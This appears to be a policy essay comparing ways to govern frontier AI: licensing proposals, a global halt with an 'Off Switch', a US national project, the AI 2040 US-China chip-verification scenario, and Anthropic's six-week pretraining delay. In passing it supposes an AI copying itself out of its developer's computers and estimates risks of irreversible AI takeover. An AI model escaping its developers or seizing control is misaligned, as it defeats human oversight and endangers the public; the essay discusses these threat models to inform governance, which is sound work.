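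Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one modeled on aircraft certification, under which the government could block or reverse a release, according to Khan. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's talking tree, Treebeard. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block internal training, through a defined process that would prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects many disputed judgments under such a system but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

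The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override those that cover the same risks. Khan warns that if this happened before the federal tests were ready, the country could have neither those state laws nor the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and agrees with him.

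### A national project and a halt side by side

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an American national project with a global halt and with light government regulation of private developers. It rates how much of each major danger would remain in each case.

| Danger | Global halt | US national project | Light regulation |
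| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People lose control of AI | Low | High | High |
| Terrorists or others misuse AI | Low | Low | High |
| Great powers go to war | Low | High | Medium |
| A bad regime becomes permanent | Medium | High | Medium |

In these ratings, moving from light regulation to a national project reduces only the danger of misuse, because fewer people could obtain the weights. War and lasting tyranny become more likely, and the danger of losing control stays as high as before.

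The ratings are judgments, and Barnett and Scher start from the belief that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Someone who expects alignment to go well would give the project a better score. The halt's scores also seem to assume that countries obey it, and it would deserve worse ones if half the world ignored it. Barnett and Scher do list the difficulty of setting up a halt among its drawbacks.

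They want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide if leaders decide to. They don't ask for an immediate halt, because too few people support one. A smaller version of the switch might cover only the United States. People who disagree about the danger could still agree to build the switch as a precaution.

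Governments might first use the switch in an emergency, such as when an AI has copied itself out of its developer's computers. They would deal with that threat, then impose a pause lasting months or years, mainly by controlling chips. If the United States had a long lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate, but if its lead were short, China would have to pause too. A longer moratorium would follow, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely.

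A national project has more ways to fail than a halt. It has to stay ahead of China, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid provoking a war, and align systems that it is building in a hurry. It must then turn its AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, and its leaders must not abuse that advantage. A halt is also hard to sustain, because it has to last a long time, through changes of government and despite better algorithms that reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. But if a halt collapses, countries go back to racing, perhaps faster because they have stockpiled chips, whereas if the project fails at alignment, a superintelligence that nobody controls may already be running.

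Governments need secure model weights, controls on chip exports and good information about foreign AI whether they intend to win an AI race or end it. Barnett and Scher also think that a national project could make a later halt easier because there would be fewer developers to stop, and that its staff could switch to designing the technology to enforce it. This is possible, but the project's leaders would have to abandon the goal they were appointed to pursue, after their work had already given China a reason to speed up.

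### A joint American and Chinese limit

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of how two rival governments could delay superintelligence without taking over their AI developers. Axios reported that its aims include spreading power across more companies and countries, whereas a national project would concentrate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how its agreement works.

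1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
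4. They agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep it under heavy guard and have it work on alignment, with superintelligence following around 2040.

Under the deal, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies would keep training and selling models. There would be no world regulator. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. The countries could also undo what the deal had allowed. They would build new data centers in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war, or give the rival a kill switch.

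The scenario doesn't extend the limit indefinitely because its writers expect the deal to weaken over time. Arms control treaties often collapse within a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only about two years. A country might also secretly train military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a program would need more than a decade to become decisive, but that estimate depends on how many chips inspectors find. If they missed 6%, the program would have four times as much computing power.

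Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can't settle which country should be ahead. The AI 2040 plan attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Friedman is probably right about the politics of 2026. The scenario assumes that American leaders make wise choices, and requires realistic behavior only from other countries. It also assumes that a series of alarming new models persuades Washington before the talks begin. A president would have to fear losing control of AI more than losing the lead over China, and so far neither forecasts nor incidents have made a president feel that way.

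### When one policy turns into the other

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the government never takes over the companies outright in the scenario. The reader doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands, or that private ownership could survive a deal with China.

Plan A would transfer several of a developer's decisions to the state. Governments would limit training, decide which data centers hold the weights, and ensure that the resulting models were available worldwide. Companies would keep their profits and products, and could choose their research within the training limits. Governments would have far more power over developers than the United States exercised in 2026, but it would mostly be power to forbid. A cap on the size of Anthropic's models would not by itself allow officials to order the company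 to build a weapon.

A government could also take over developers to stop them. An owner can end a training run without proving to a court that the run breaks a rule, and can lock up existing weights, which a ban on new training would not cover. A takeover makes the most sense for locking up those weights. Otherwise it is an expensive and incomplete way to stop AI. It does not bind a competitor that the government left in private hands, a startup that hires the departing researchers, or a developer abroad. It also leaves the next president with an intact AI developer that he or she may restart.

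Licensing can become state control if officials have enough discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares four ways to slow American developers, some of which leave officials much less discretion than others:

- A pause. Companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, so they have none left for training.
- Fixed shares of computing power. For example, at least 70% goes to customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes.
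- A limit on automated research. Companies may use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk. Outside assessors with access like an employee's estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a maximum.

The group thought a well-run limit on risk would be best because it would reward a company for making its systems safer, not only for slowing down. Its example limit is a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. That is alarmingly high, since three companies at that level for 18 months would together reach about 42%. The group chose this limit because, in the same example, it put the risk of racing at full speed at 75%.

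It also warned that a malicious government could misuse risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule about computing power would treat every frontier developer alike. By December, Lifland was citing the group's view that approval based on safety arguments was the wrong method for now. A drawback of uniform rules is that they slow a careful company as much as a reckless one, but the secret, case-by-case framework of 2026 shows that the worry about discretion is realistic.

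A licensing requirement remains a rule for stopping dangerous systems if the authority's only power is to refuse a license, it applies a published standard, and it would give any company with the same evidence the same answer. The requirement becomes a form of state control when approval depends on something unrelated to the model's safety.

### Who stops the state's own project

If the government builds the most powerful AI, a rule meant to stop dangerous systems has to apply to the government. S. 2938 probably would not. It says that "no person" may deploy an advanced system without taking part in the program, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in 2019. A private contractor working on a national project might still be covered, but the Energy Secretary would oversee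 testing of its models. Gladstone AI wants the Energy Department to supervise a national project, so one official could be responsible for both building the country's most powerful AI and reporting on its dangers.

The United States has had this problem with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress passed a law in 1974 to split it up. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of civilian reactors but not weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board that can investigate those plants and make recommendations, which the Energy Secretary may reject. The board's role is close to what OpenAI proposes for CAISI, except that the developer here is the government.

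A law could do better by naming federal agencies and their contractors, and by giving a body outside the department that runs the project the power to stop them. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, with a veto over large training runs, would be one such body. Public ownership would make such a body more important, because a government invested in AI companies has a reason to let them continue.

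Any domestic body can still lose its independence if the president replaces its members or ignores it. Foreign inspectors are harder to silence, and their government would have good reason to object if the United States broke the limit. This is an advantage of an international halt regardless of whether the United States can beat or trust China. However, the inspectors could not physically stop an American training run, and the United States could expel them, so they would mainly serve to warn of violations.

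### Six weeks of restraint at one company

Without a law, companies decide whether to stop. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to alignment projects.

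Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Amodei was measuring the delay to one model rather than to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the postponed training run can presumably use its results.

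The group expects more from another step that Anthropic is experimenting with. The company will wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would delay superintelligence, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

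| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay white-collar automation by up to five months. His estimates assume that companies wait this long throughout the period of rapid progress, and the upper estimate also assumes that they do so for every small improvement. Even then, the delay would be modest because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

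Anthropic's pause yielded only two or three days, more because of what the company paused than because it acted alone. A law that made every developer postpone pretraining by six weeks but left the rest of their research untouched would probably achieve little as well.

A company that pauses alone can't delay the frontier by more than its own lead. A binding rule for American companies could raise that limit to the country's lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A longer delay would need China's agreement.

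Anthropic's pause may have other benefits that the estimate leaves out. Better security could prevent a theft that would speed up a rival, and the reassigned staff may make progress on alignment. Amodei also hopes that good practices spread when customers and job candidates reward them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race by racing itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails, though doing so is easier than copying the pause.

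Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down at the most dangerous stage and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Both men still want the government to have the power to forbid a training run, and neither asks it to take over a company.
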